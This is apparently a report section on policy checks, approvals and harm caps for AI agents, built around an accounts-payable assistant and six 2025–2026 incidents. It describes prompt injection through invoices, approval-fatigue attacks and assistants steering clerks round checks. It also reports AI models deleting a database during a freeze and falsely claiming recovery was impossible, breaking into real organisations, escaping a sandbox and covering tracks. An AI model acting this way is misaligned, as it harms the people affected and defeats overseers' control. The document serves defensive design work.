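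The company can limit this loss with a second cap. If clerks needed a colleague's agreement to approve more than $100,000 in any 24 hours, one inattentive clerk could lose at most that much in a day, however many false invoices arrived. The company could also measure its own clerks' catch rate by occasionally mixing in a false invoice that can't lead to a real payment.

### How many questions the invoice rules create

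Lowering the $10,000 threshold would send more payments to clerks, and how many more depends on the company's invoices. Suppose that, of the 40 that arrive each day, 70% are for $500 or less (averaging $200), 15% for $500 to $1,000 (averaging $700), 11% for $1,000 to $5,000 (averaging $2,000), 2.5% for $5,000 to $10,000 (averaging $7,000) and 1.5% for more. The assistant would then pay about $25,600 a day automatically under the current rules, so the $40,000 cap leaves some room for busy days. The caps in the table leave roughly the same amount of room at each threshold.

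| Ask a clerk about payments above | Questions a day | Average automatic payments a day | Suitable cap per 24 hours | Harm bound for a 63-hour weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.6 | $25,600 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| $5,000 | 1.6 | $18,600 | $29,000 | $87,000 |
| $1,000 | 6 | $9,800 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| $500 | 12 | $5,600 | $9,000 | $27,000 |
| $0 | 40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The bound falls only because the cap falls with the threshold. If the company asked about every payment above $1,000 but left the cap at $40,000, the clerks would have ten times as many questions to answer, and the bound would still be $120,000 because an attacker could make 40 payments of $1,000 instead of 4 of $10,000.

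The last row's bound of $0 covers only automatic payments. Every payment in that row goes to a clerk, so the company's protection depends on somebody reading 40 requests a day, nearly all of them genuine. At five minutes each, that would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, compared with half an hour for six questions and 8 minutes for 1.6.

For this company, a $5,000 threshold looks better than $10,000, since it adds one question a day and reduces the bound by more than a quarter. A $1,000 threshold would be better still if someone had half an hour a day to answer the questions. Below $1,000, the number of questions doubles and the bound falls by only $18,000. These counts exclude the extra questions on days when payments reach the cap. They also exclude questions about re-approving changed tools, which arise mostly when a supplier releases an update.

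A clerk can also answer some questions together. If 20 suppliers each send the same invoice every month, the clerk could approve one schedule with each supplier's name and a maximum amount, and the check could then allow matching payments. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people may give one schedule more thought than 20 separate requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested another alternative to repeated prompts, but its 16 participants were too few to show whether people would notice a rare attack.

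### An approval for one payment

When the check asks a clerk to approve a payment, the approval should apply only to the exact payment the clerk saw. Kodathala and colleagues take this idea from European payment rules, under which the code a customer enters must be tied to the amount and the payee, and must stop working if either changes. They add that, for assistants, the approval counts as independent protection only if someone who controls the assistant can't produce it.

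A "yes" in the assistant's chat window fails this condition if the assistant, or anyone else who can write there, can supply it. The `confirm=true` argument in Yao and colleagues' experiment also fails, because the models added it themselves. A code sent to the clerk's phone is harder for the assistant to produce, but if it doesn't specify which payment it approves, an attacker can use it for a different one.

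For a $30,000 payment to Northfield Paper, an approval based on Kodathala and colleagues' design would work as follows.

1. The policy check returns "ask a person". The enforcement point stores the exact call, with the vendor, invoice number and amount, and adds the bank account from the vendor register.
2. A program outside the assistant's control writes the request that the clerk sees, using only the stored values. If the screen shows the assistant's explanation at all, it is in a separate box with a label that marks it as untrusted.
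3. The clerk approves with a passkey, a secret key that stays on their phone. The phone signs a hash of the stored payment together with a number that identifies this request.
4. The program confirms that the signature is valid and hasn't expired, marks the approval as used, and pays from the stored values in the same operation. If the assistant has sent different values in the meantime, nothing happens.

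Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, recommends that the program check the conditions again just before acting, because the vendor may have been removed from the list since the clerk approved the payment. If the payment goes through but the confirmation doesn't reach the assistant, the assistant may try again. The article recommends that the program respond to an identical request with the original receipt and not make a second payment.

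Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to show that under their design an approved action can't be swapped for another or run twice. Their guarantee that the person approved the action that ran depends on three assumptions: the person decides from the trusted part of the screen, nobody else can register the first passkey, and the screen shows the same action that the phone signs. If any one of these is dropped, Tamarin finds an attack.

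They also ran scripted attacks. When an approval wasn't tied to a specific action, every attempt to substitute a different action afterwards succeeded, but none succeeded against the full design. This matters in practice because in four of the eight agent frameworks where the team could test it, the action could change after somebody had approved it.

The wording of the request mattered as much as the signature. The team gave requests to 15 language models acting as approvers, since some products already use models for this. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the assistant's description, and 98% when they saw a request written from the actual call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked suspicious.

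No people took part in these experiments, so they don't show how well a clerk would do. A separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted screen on the same computer, because the tests never included an attacker who controlled that screen. In simulations of a tired approver, a compromised assistant that asked repeatedly still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even though the gateway limits how many requests can wait at once and locks the assistant out after three refusals.

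An option to "allow similar" payments in future is convenient but risky. In the simulations, it cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 20% to 0% when the approver read the request but sometimes missed details. When the approver often clicked without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved later payments. The accounts department should let the finance controller create standing permissions, and should keep the option off the screen that clerks use all day.

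### Advice that a person carries out

An assistant can avoid these checks by persuading somebody else to act. If it tells a clerk to pay Northfield Group $48,000 and the clerk does so on the bank's website, the enforcement point has no tool call to hold. The vendor list and the cap don't apply, and the harm bound doesn't include the payment.

Several of the safeguards make this route more likely. When an alert suspends the payment tool, or the policy check is down, clerks pay through the bank's website so that suppliers still get their money. A compromised assistant could provoke a run of denials and then tell the clerk, truthfully, that automatic payments are unavailable and that this invoice is due today. An assistant might do this even without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that assistants try to find another way when they are refused permission. Vuppala describes a test in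 which an assistant that was supposed to file access requests learned that the dashboard's owner was away and tried to grant the access itself, and an assistant without that ability may well ask a person to do it.

The assistant can also give persuasive reasons. Anthropic hides Claude Code's own messages from the classifier so that the assistant can't argue for a dangerous command by claiming, for example, that the user approved it earlier. A clerk can compare an invoice with a purchase order, but a persuasive assistant can defeat that check by convincing the clerk that it isn't necessary this time.

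For payments that go through the check, the company can also keep the assistant's arguments away from clerks. In one set of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, where the approver believed whatever the assistant wrote, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the request included the assistant's explanation, even though it also showed the true details, and 5% of the time when the request left the explanation out. A clerk approving a $30,000 payment needs the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, and the software can fetch all three without the assistant.

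This doesn't work for advice, because the clerk asked for the assistant's opinion and has to read it. The company can instead apply the rules where the payment happens. If its bank allows restrictions on each clerk's account, the company could require a second person to approve any new payee and any payment above $10,000. A clerk who believed the story about Northfield Group would then have to convince a colleague who hadn't spoken to the assistant. That colleague should phone Northfield on the number in the vendor register, since the invoice and the assistant's message might both give the attacker's number.

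Smaller payments to existing payees would still go through on one clerk's decision. The company could find some of these afterwards by comparing each day's bank statement with the payments the policy check approved. Any payments the check had not approved came from a person, and if the assistant had recommended one shortly beforehand, somebody should look at the invoice again.

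## What companies have put into their products

Several large software companies now offer policy checks for AI assistants. The products differ in where they pause a proposed action to check it, who writes the rules, and whether a fixed rule or a language model decides if the action can proceed. The companies' own pages are good evidence of which features customers can use, but not of how well those features work or how many customers have turned them on.

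Amazon's check has been generally available the longest, since 3 March 2026, as part of Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running assistants (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Microsoft released an open-source toolkit a month later (Microsoft, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, 2026). The toolkit is still in public preview, according to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft ACS Adds Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reported that by June Microsoft had added the Agent Control Specification (ACS), a standard way to describe when an assistant's software must check its rules. Google's version, called semantic governance policies, was in preview in November 2026.

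Oracle has published two designs but no product. It calls its formal policy verification a "conceptual reference architecture" and says its Intent Authorization Engine, a working prototype, is "not a new OCI service" (OCI is Oracle's cloud). *Zero risk isn't the job*, by Clinton (2026) at Anthropic, describes the limits that administrators can set in Claude Cowork, an assistant that acts for the employee using it.

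| Product or design | Where it holds the action | Who writes the rules | What decides | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore policy | At a gateway between the assistant and its tools | Security, compliance and operations teams | Fixed rules, which can use a model's scores | The assistant gets an error instead of the tool's result |
| Microsoft ACS | At up to eight points in the software that runs the assistant | Security or compliance teams | Fixed rules, a classifier, or both | The assistant gets a message, or the software asks a person |
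| Google semantic governance | At a gateway between the assistant and its model | Administrators and compliance teams, in plain English | A language model | The assistant gets a denial with reasons instead of the tool call |
| Oracle's formal policy verification | Between the assistant's plan and the system that would carry it out | Policy owners | Fixed rules | That system gets "deny" with the rule and the reason, and has to be set up to obey |
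| Claude Cowork | In the list of actions available to the assistant | The company's administrators | Fixed settings | The assistant never has the action to propose |

Google's check runs the earliest of these, examining the model's reply before the assistant's own software receives it. If that software had been altered and then changed a payment, the check would miss it. Microsoft's toolkit runs as part of the assistant's Python software, not in the operating system, and its documentation recommends separate containers for stronger isolation. Without them, hostile code running alongside the check might be able to interfere with it.

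AgentCore's gateway is separate from the assistant, but it checks only the MCP tool calls that go through it. MCP servers can also offer documents and ready-made prompts, and AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* says the gateway always lets these through. If a server offered the payroll as a document, the gateway's rules wouldn't stop the assistant from reading it.

### A Cedar rule for the accounts assistant

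AgentCore's rules were first written in Cedar, the language whose speed the previous section compared with Rego's. The rule below follows a pattern AWS publishes for refunds. It covers the last row of the accounts policy, which lets payments of up to $10,000 to approved vendors go through without a clerk.

```
1  permit (
2    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
3    action == AgentCore::Action::"Accounts___pay_invoice",
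4    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-west-2:123456789012:gateway/accounts"
5  )
6  when {
7    principal.hasTag("username") &&
8    principal.getTag("username") == "accounts-assistant" &&
9    ["Northfield Paper", "Dale Stationery"].contains(context.input.vendor) &&
10   context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
11   context.input.amount_cents <= 1000000
12 };
```

The line numbers are not part of the rule.

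| Line | What it means | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow a call that meets every condition below, unless another rule forbids it | – |
| 2 | The caller has logged in through OAuth, a common login standard | The login system |
| 3 | The call is to `pay_invoice`, on the server that the company has named `Accounts` | The model's tool call |
| 4–5 | The call came through this gateway, and the list of who, what and where ends | The gateway |
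| 6–8 | The extra conditions begin: the login has a username, and it is the accounts assistant's | The login system |
| 9 | The vendor is on the list | The model's tool call |
| 10 | The amount is more than zero, which excludes the negative payments that the Open Agent Passport's sample refund rules would miss | The model's tool call |
| 11–12 | The amount is at most 1,000,000 cents, or $10,000, and the rule ends | The model's tool call |

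The third column matters because the model can't alter anything that comes from the login, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains. The model can put any value in the vendor and amount fields, but lines 9 to 11 reject values outside the limits. The rule uses cents because AgentCore gives whole numbers and decimals different types in Cedar, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, and whole numbers are simpler to compare.

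The vendor list is written into the rule because Cedar can't look up the company's register. Adding a vendor requires editing the rule, which is inconvenient but prevents an assistant that can edit the register from approving vendors on its own.

Under this rule, the $7,200 payment to Northfield Paper goes ahead. The $48,000 request for Northfield Group fails, and the assistant gets an error saying that no policy applies. A legitimate $30,000 payment to Northfield Paper would get the same error, because AgentCore has no option to ask a person. The error doesn't identify the failed condition, so a compromised assistant learns little about the limits, but an uncompromised one can't tell a clerk why the payment failed.

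A company can also write the rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. One program tests whether the translation refers to real tools and arguments, and a solver checks for rules that allow everything or can never apply. Neither check shows whether the rule matches what the company wanted. For example, in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated limit is "$500 or less" but the rule tests for less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

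The solver can also compare an edited rule with the old one, as Zelkova does for cloud permissions. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an editor changes it to exclude them only in orders of more than 200. The solver reports that the new version is more permissive, because it allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items and the old version would not have.

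### A daily cap in AgentCore

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't enforce the $40,000 cap. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language whose rules can also depend on an assistant's earlier calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). In its *Policy authoring guide*, AWS now tells AgentCore customers to write their rules in Dogwood, which also accepts every valid Cedar rule.

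Dogwood can total payments over a rolling period, and AgentCore allows periods of up to 24 hours, which is what the cap requires. The rule has to count requested transfers rather than completed ones, because otherwise payments that arrive together can exceed the cap, as they can when the ledger is out of date. In an example from InfoQ, a $5,000 cap on completed transfers lets through three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 each, while the same cap on requests stops the third.

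The bigger problem is that the total covers only one session, and the caller decides when a session starts. The caller is the customer's own software, which attaches a session ID to each request, and a new ID resets the total to zero. If the accounts software opened a new session for every invoice, the cap would apply to each invoice separately and wouldn't limit their combined total. Injected text can't change the ID unless the software lets the model choose it, but altered software could. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller.

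An ordinary rule change also resets the total. AWS's *Temporal policies* says that adding or updating one of these rules ends the current sessions, and new ones start with no history. If the assistant had paid out $40,000 in the morning, an edit at noon would let it pay another $40,000. Rule sets that use these conditions also can't go through Cedar's formal analysis. The company would do better to keep the total in its own ledger and have the payment program reserve the money there.

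Session history is better suited to checking approvals. One AWS rule permits a sale of shares only if, within the past hour, an approval tool returned "approved" for the same stock and number of shares. The accounts department could write a similar rule for the $30,000 payment, requiring an approval that matches the vendor, invoice number and amount. That approval would have to come from a clerk's phone, and the assistant would have to be unable to supply it.

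AWS also publishes a pattern for single-use approvals, which denies a second transfer once the first has completed. Two transfers sent at the same moment might still both get through, so the payment program has to mark the approval as used before it pays.

### Removing an action altogether

The Claude Cowork controls that Clinton describes limit which actions the assistant can take, but not amounts. An administrator can let the assistant draft emails but not send them, or read files but not delete them. The controls remove forbidden actions from the assistant's list of tools. AgentCore similarly hides a tool if the rules would deny every possible call to it. The accounts department could use either method to remove the tool that edits suppliers' email addresses, so that an attacker could not use it to redirect a supplier's update link.

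Removing an action from the list doesn't always stop an assistant from doing it another way. Clinton warns that an assistant with a browser or a command line could delete a production database even if its database connector had no delete action.

He also describes an assistant that Anthropic used to handle outages and security incidents. It could read logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but couldn't edit code. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the assistant found the cause before any person had arrived, and asked another assistant over Slack, which could edit code, to write a fix. The second assistant wrote the fix, and a person reviewed it before it went into production.

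Clinton concludes that a company should limit what an assistant can access and do, rather than rely on the current model being unable to do something. The human review was one such limit, and it worked. But the first assistant had more authority than its list of tools suggested, because one of those tools let it ask a more powerful assistant for help. Anyone comparing an assistant's authority before and after an update should therefore include the programs that read its messages.

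### Who should judge

AWS gives three reasons for using fixed rules: they produce repeatable answers that the model can't influence, compliance officers can read them, and a solver can analyse them before anyone relies on them.

A fixed rule can test only the fields it is given, and sometimes none of them shows why an action is wrong. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* retells an example from Google, in which a finance team's assistant can search files, send email and delete drafts. The assistant reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts. The assistant has permission to delete drafts and the call is in the correct form, so the call is wrong only because the user never asked for it.

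Google gives this decision to a language model, the judge. Google Cloud says the judge compares each proposed call with the user's request, the conversation so far and the company's plain-English rules. The call must fit the request and comply with the rules, although a company can turn off the first test. In the Forecasts example, the judge denies the deletion. It also enforces a rule that unreleased results may go only to company addresses before the earnings announcement, so it allows an email to the controller but blocks one to an outside investor. A fixed rule could check the addresses, but another program would have to recognise unreleased results in the text.

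Oracle's prototype deals with the same problem by locking the user's request at the start, much as TraceGrant does. If the user asks for this month's sales report, the prototype lets the assistant read that file but not delete it, even if the user has permission to do both.

Google's judge runs later and reads the conversation, which may include the attacker's text, so an injection that fools the assistant might fool the judge too. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, acknowledges that its verdicts "may vary" and recommends a trial run before enforcing them. The judge must also be given any fact that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings announcement. It doesn't check streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires the assistant to call its model without streaming.

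Some of Google's examples would work better as fixed rules. One tells the judge not to process refunds above $75. Comparing a refund with $75 takes no judgement, and a company gains nothing by letting the answer vary.

The judge would also be less useful to the accounts assistant than to someone making a specific request, because the assistant's standing instruction is to pay invoices as they arrive, and a made-up $9,900 invoice from Northfield Paper fits that instruction. A plain-English rule might help with larger invoices, such as a rule to deny payment if the invoice contains a claim that somebody has waived the usual review. That could stop a false $48,000 invoice from Northfield Paper before it reached a clerk who might believe it.

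### Microsoft's banking assistant

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes two problems the company found when it tested a demonstration assistant for bank customers. A fixed rule suited only one of them. The team used ASSERT, an open-source program that turns a written requirement into test conversations, runs them and records every tool call.

The assistant was required to verify authorisation before reading or changing the records of sensitive customers, such as VIPs. The developers had already written a fixed check that worked for deposit accounts, but the services they added later, for loans, brokerage accounts and client records, never called it. This violates Anderson's first condition, that the check must run on every access, and reading the check's own code wouldn't have revealed the problem.

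The assistant broke the requirement in 8% of cases on a set of 72 prompts. A stricter prompt reduced this only to 6%, which would be four failures instead of six if the percentages cover all 72 prompts. A single rule in ACS, written in Rego and applied to every service, reduced it to zero. All three versions handled every legitimate request correctly.

The rule checks a field called `risk_tier` in each customer's record. If the field is missing, the published code treats the customer as "standard" and doesn't block the call, so a new service that left the field out would recreate the original problem. Treating a missing value as restricted would be safer.

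The published part of the rule also runs after the assistant's tool has fetched the record. This can work for a rule about reading records, because the software can still withhold the record from the model. A rule about payments has to run before the tool call, because withholding the receipt wouldn't reverse the payment.

The second problem was coercion. Customers claimed authority that nobody had verified and pressured the assistant to act. Their requests were otherwise correctly formed, and no field distinguished them from legitimate ones. The assistant's prompt already explained that logging in doesn't authorise a customer to do everything, and its software looked for suspicious keywords.

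The team tested two remedies, a stricter prompt and a classifier, on 120 new cases. Each stopped every improper action. The original assistant had mishandled 27% of legitimate requests. That rate stayed the same with the classifier but rose to 47% with the stricter prompt.

Microsoft says these figures illustrate a method and don't measure how often such failures happen in real use. The cases were synthetic, and Microsoft made both the tests and the controls. The gap in coverage is the more useful finding for other companies, because they could easily make the same mistake. For example, an accounts department that started with invoices and added refunds a year later might forget to connect the refund tool to its policy check.

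### Combining fixed rules with a model's judgement

A company can use both fixed rules and a model judge, and the safest way to combine them is to require approval from both. Google Cloud can enforce fixed access policies at the same gateway as its model judge, and Google recommends keeping such controls in place. If a payment needs both approvals, the judge can't allow one that the rules forbid, so the limit on harm holds even if an attacker controls the judge completely. The judge can still block payments that the rules would have allowed, but a mistaken denial only causes a delay.

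The guarantee no longer holds if the model can overrule a denial. A company might be tempted to allow this for suppliers who look genuine but aren't on the list yet. An attacker would then only need to persuade the model, which is what Northfield Group's $48,000 invoice was written to do.

AWS also lets fixed rules use a model's output. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that customers could use results from AWS's content filters in their rules, such as a score for a suspected prompt attack. In one published example, a transfer goes ahead only if the running total is below 60,000, the filter finds no account numbers in the request, and the caller isn't in a blocked group. The filter may make mistakes, but if its result can only block a transfer, they can't override the limit on the total. Microsoft supports much the same arrangement in ACS,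 where a classifier or a language model can label a call before the rules are applied.

Two checks protect much less than they appear to if the same trick defeats both. Oracle's prototype tests each action against the user's request and, separately, against company policy. In its example, a user asks an assistant for a sales report, and the assistant tries to open another team's private report. The first test might allow this because the action is a request to read a report, but the second denies it because the report belongs to another team. If an invoice contains text meant to trick the assistant, a model judge that reads the same text could be tricked too, so it is a less independent second check than a rule that reads only the vendor and the amount.

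AWS and Google let a company try new rules without enforcing them. AWS's version, called "log-only," records what the new rule would have decided, while the active rules still control the result. The accounts department could enforce its vendor list and payment limits from the first day, and leave a model judge in trial mode until the department knew how many genuine invoices the judge would refuse. The trial should also have an end date, because a judge left in that mode will record a fraudulent payment and let it through.

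## Incident reports: which safeguards would have helped

Incident reports describe what happened when a safeguard was missing, broken or in the wrong place. For each of the six cases below, from 2025 and 2026, we consider whether a rule that somebody could reasonably have written beforehand would have denied the harmful action, whether a capability-change alert would have fired, and whether a regime-shift alert would have come early enough to prevent most of the harm. Most of the answers are inferences, because nobody has rerun these incidents with the safeguards in place.

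### Rules that existed only in a prompt

In July 2025, a coding assistant made by Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. The database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies. No attacker was involved, and Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, he warned the assistant eleven times in capital letters.

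A rule that denied every change during the freeze would have stopped the deletion. Lemkin had thought of this rule before the deletion, but he had no way to enforce it, and SaaStr says that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible. A narrower rule against deleting live data would have been harder to apply, because test and live data were in the same database, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised.

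A capability-change alert probably would not have fired, because the assistant already had access to the database. That access became more dangerous once the database held real records, but this could have happened without any change to a tool or credential. A regime-shift alert could have detected that the assistant had already changed code during the freeze. But Lemkin apparently knew about those changes, because he had complained to the assistant that he couldn't enforce a pause, so he needed a way to remove its write access more than another warning.

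The assistant then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered it manually. If he had believed the assistant, he might have lost the data for good, and no check on tool calls would have prevented that. Fortune also reports that the assistant said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This is poor evidence of the cause, since the assistant had also been wrong about the recovery.

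Replit responded by separating production data from development data and restricting the assistant to the development database by default. Its later documentation describes production and development databases that run on different infrastructure. This is a better remedy than another warning because it reduces what the assistant can delete.

Anthropic had a similar problem in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model has to break into a machine on a test network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open, and three models broke into the systems of three real organisations:

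- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

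A firewall rule that blocked every outbound connection from the test machines would have prevented all three. As with Replit, the rule could have been written beforehand, because everyone involved had intended the environment to be isolated.

An alert that compared the declared settings would have missed the problem, since those settings showed "no internet access" throughout. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each run would have found it. Anthropic agrees that checking the internet paths beforehand would have helped, and so would monitoring the logs in real time.

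This is the strongest case for a regime-shift alert. In a sealed environment the normal number of outside connections is zero, so a monitor can raise an alert at the first connection, without a baseline or a cumulative score. An alert on the first few of those 9,000 targets would probably have come well before the break-in. The malicious package did its damage within an hour, so a program would have had to stop the run without waiting for a person.

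Actual detection was much slower. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found that incident only in August.

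The incidents also show how little a company can rely on the model to notice that something is wrong. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 considered early on that its target might be real but concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it had already broken in. A working firewall would have blocked all three. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would also have blocked this behaviour, but it had left them off to measure what the models could do.

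### A barrier that failed

OpenAI's incident of July 2026 is harder to learn from because its test environment really was isolated. According to Anthropic's summary, several OpenAI models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule against outside connections was presumably already in force, so a second one enforced by the same software would have made no difference, though a separate barrier that didn't share the flaw might have helped.

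Comparing versions would probably have found nothing either, because the flaw existed before the models used it. Monitoring behaviour is more promising. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters report, says investigators found that roughly 700 agents had acted as a coordinated swarm, which should look very different from ordinary test runs. But the agents also often tried to cover their tracks, so a monitor would have needed records they couldn't alter.

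### Harm that never appeared in a tool call

The other three cases involve the software around the model. In each, a policy check on the model's tool calls would have found nothing suspicious.

The first incident involved Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs as a VS Code extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system used an access token with too many permissions. An outsider used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. The code contained an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and it failed only because of a syntax error.

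According to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), Mend.io's vulnerability database entry for this flaw, the added code ran when the extension started and was meant to call the assistant's separate command-line tool. It needed no request from the user, and a check inside the extension might have missed the deletions. A sandbox enforced by the operating system could have protected most of the files, and the user's cloud permissions could have blocked the deletion of cloud resources. Requiring two people to approve every change before release would have kept the code from leaving AWS, provided the token couldn't bypass that rule too.

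Comparing the two versions' tool schemas would probably have shown no difference, but comparing their code would have shown a new instruction to delete things. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that the outsider added the code on 13 July and AWS released it on 17 July, which left four days to make that comparison. A regime-shift alert on users' machines would have come too late, because the code, if it had worked, could have begun deleting files as soon as the extension started.

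In the code editor Cursor, a project's configuration file lists the MCP servers that the assistant can use and the command that starts each one. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor asked the user to approve each server once and then remembered only its name. Anyone who could edit a shared project could change the command after the approval, and Cursor would run the new command without asking. Tenable, a security company, says nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

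A capability-change alert would have worked here, judging by the one Cursor has since added. Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a new version on 29 July. When the researchers tested it, any change to the configuration, even an added space, required a new approval. A policy check on tool calls wouldn't have helped, because Cursor ran the command when the user opened the project, before the model had proposed anything. A list of commands allowed to start a server could have blocked the command. A regime-shift alert would have missed the first run but might have caught a later one, since the command ran again each time the project opened.

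The same kind of weakness has since appeared elsewhere. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that allowed the software behind Amazon Q to automatically run commands from a project's configuration files once the user had agreed to trust the project.

Cursor's fix covers the configuration file but not the software that the file starts. If the file tells the editor to run the newest release of a package, a new release can change what the tool does while the file stays the same.

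That gap matters in cases like postmark-mcp, a package that let assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, which an impostor had published under its name. The first fifteen versions worked as expected. The sixteenth added one line that secretly copied every email to an outside address.

The assistant proposed an ordinary email to an ordinary recipient and received a normal confirmation. A policy check would have allowed the call, because the tool added the extra recipient afterwards. A company's mail system could have caught this by comparing the recipients on the approved call with those on the outgoing message, much as a payment program can be restricted to paying the stored account. Few companies would have thought of this rule before September 2025.

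Koi, the security company that exposed the package, says the new version added only the hidden copy, so the schema probably didn't change. Koi also says its own software flagged the new version, so some comparisons of releases can catch a change like this, but Koi sells that software and hasn't published a test of its false alarm rate. A monitor on the mail logs would soon have detected that one unfamiliar address was receiving a copy of every email. By then the first emails would have been sent, perhaps with passwords in them, and nobody could have retrieved them.

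A company might instead allow only packages published by the service they claim to represent. This rule would have stopped postmark-mcp. OSV, a public database of software flaws, also lists three malicious versions of an MCP server that appeared under the name of another company, Postman. The rule might not have stopped those, because checking the publisher's name doesn't help if an attacker has taken over a genuine publisher's account.

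### The answers side by side

An asterisk marks an inferred answer. The others are based on a test, or on a statement by a company that was involved or investigated.

| Case | Would a plausible rule have denied the action? | Would a capability-change alert have fired? | Would a regime-shift alert have come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Yes, if software had enforced the freeze* | No, the assistant already had the access* | There were early signs, but the owner already knew of them* |
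| Anthropic's evaluations | Yes, a block on outside connections* | Only if it tested the connection itself* | Anthropic says real-time monitoring would have helped; the run would also have had to stop automatically* |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No, the models got past a barrier that was in place | Probably not* | Possibly, with records that the agents couldn't alter* |
| Amazon Q Developer | Not at the tool call, but a review before release could have* | Not from the schema, but from the code* | No* |
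| Cursor's approvals | Not at the tool call, but a list of permitted start-up commands could have* | Yes, and the corrected version now asks again | Not for the first run* |
| postmark-mcp | Not at the tool call, but a check in the mail system could have* | Not from the schema*; Koi says its software flagged the new version | Only after the first emails had gone* |

None of the six reports describes a policy check that examined the whole harmful action and wrongly allowed it. In the Replit and Anthropic cases, nothing enforced the rule. In the OpenAI case, the models broke through the controls. In the other three, the harmful step happened somewhere that a check on tool calls wouldn't have covered. Microsoft found a similar gap in its banking exercise, where newer services never called the check. A company with limited time should therefore probably list the ways an action can happen without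 a check before it refines the wording of individual rules.

In several cases, the software was also using authority that somebody had given it. Replit's assistant had permission to change the database, Amazon's token could write to the repository, and postmark-mcp had to be able to send email. Alerts about new authority can't help when the original authority was too broad. A company has to review the original authority once, before it approves the first version as the baseline for all later ones.

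The cases also suggest a rule about updates. If a company requires permission for each update, the policy check could deny any release less than 14 days old. AWS announced the problem with Amazon Q six days after releasing the affected version. The Hacker News (2025) dates the harmful version of postmark-mcp to 17 September, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public warning about it, appeared nine days later. PyPI's security systems removed the package involved in Anthropic's test after about an hour. A 14-day wait would have avoided all three releases.

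Waiting would also delay repairs. A company that waited 14 days before installing Cursor's corrected version would have installed it on 12 August, a week after Charikov and colleagues published the details of the flaw. An exception for security fixes wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Cursor's release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw. Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the problem first, so it protects much less against an attack aimed at one company.

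### How far to trust the reports

When a policy check denies a harmful payment, the denial is usually logged but not reported publicly. Published incidents are therefore mostly cases in which safeguards failed or were absent, and they can't show how often checks work or how common each kind of failure is. None of these six incidents began with indirect prompt injection, the attack used in most of the controlled tests, but six cases are far too few to conclude that such attacks are rare.

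Near-misses are especially likely to stay private. The Amazon Q case became widely known after the hacker described it to a reporter, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed an incident. In another incident, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose it until Reuters reported it, according to the Business Times article.

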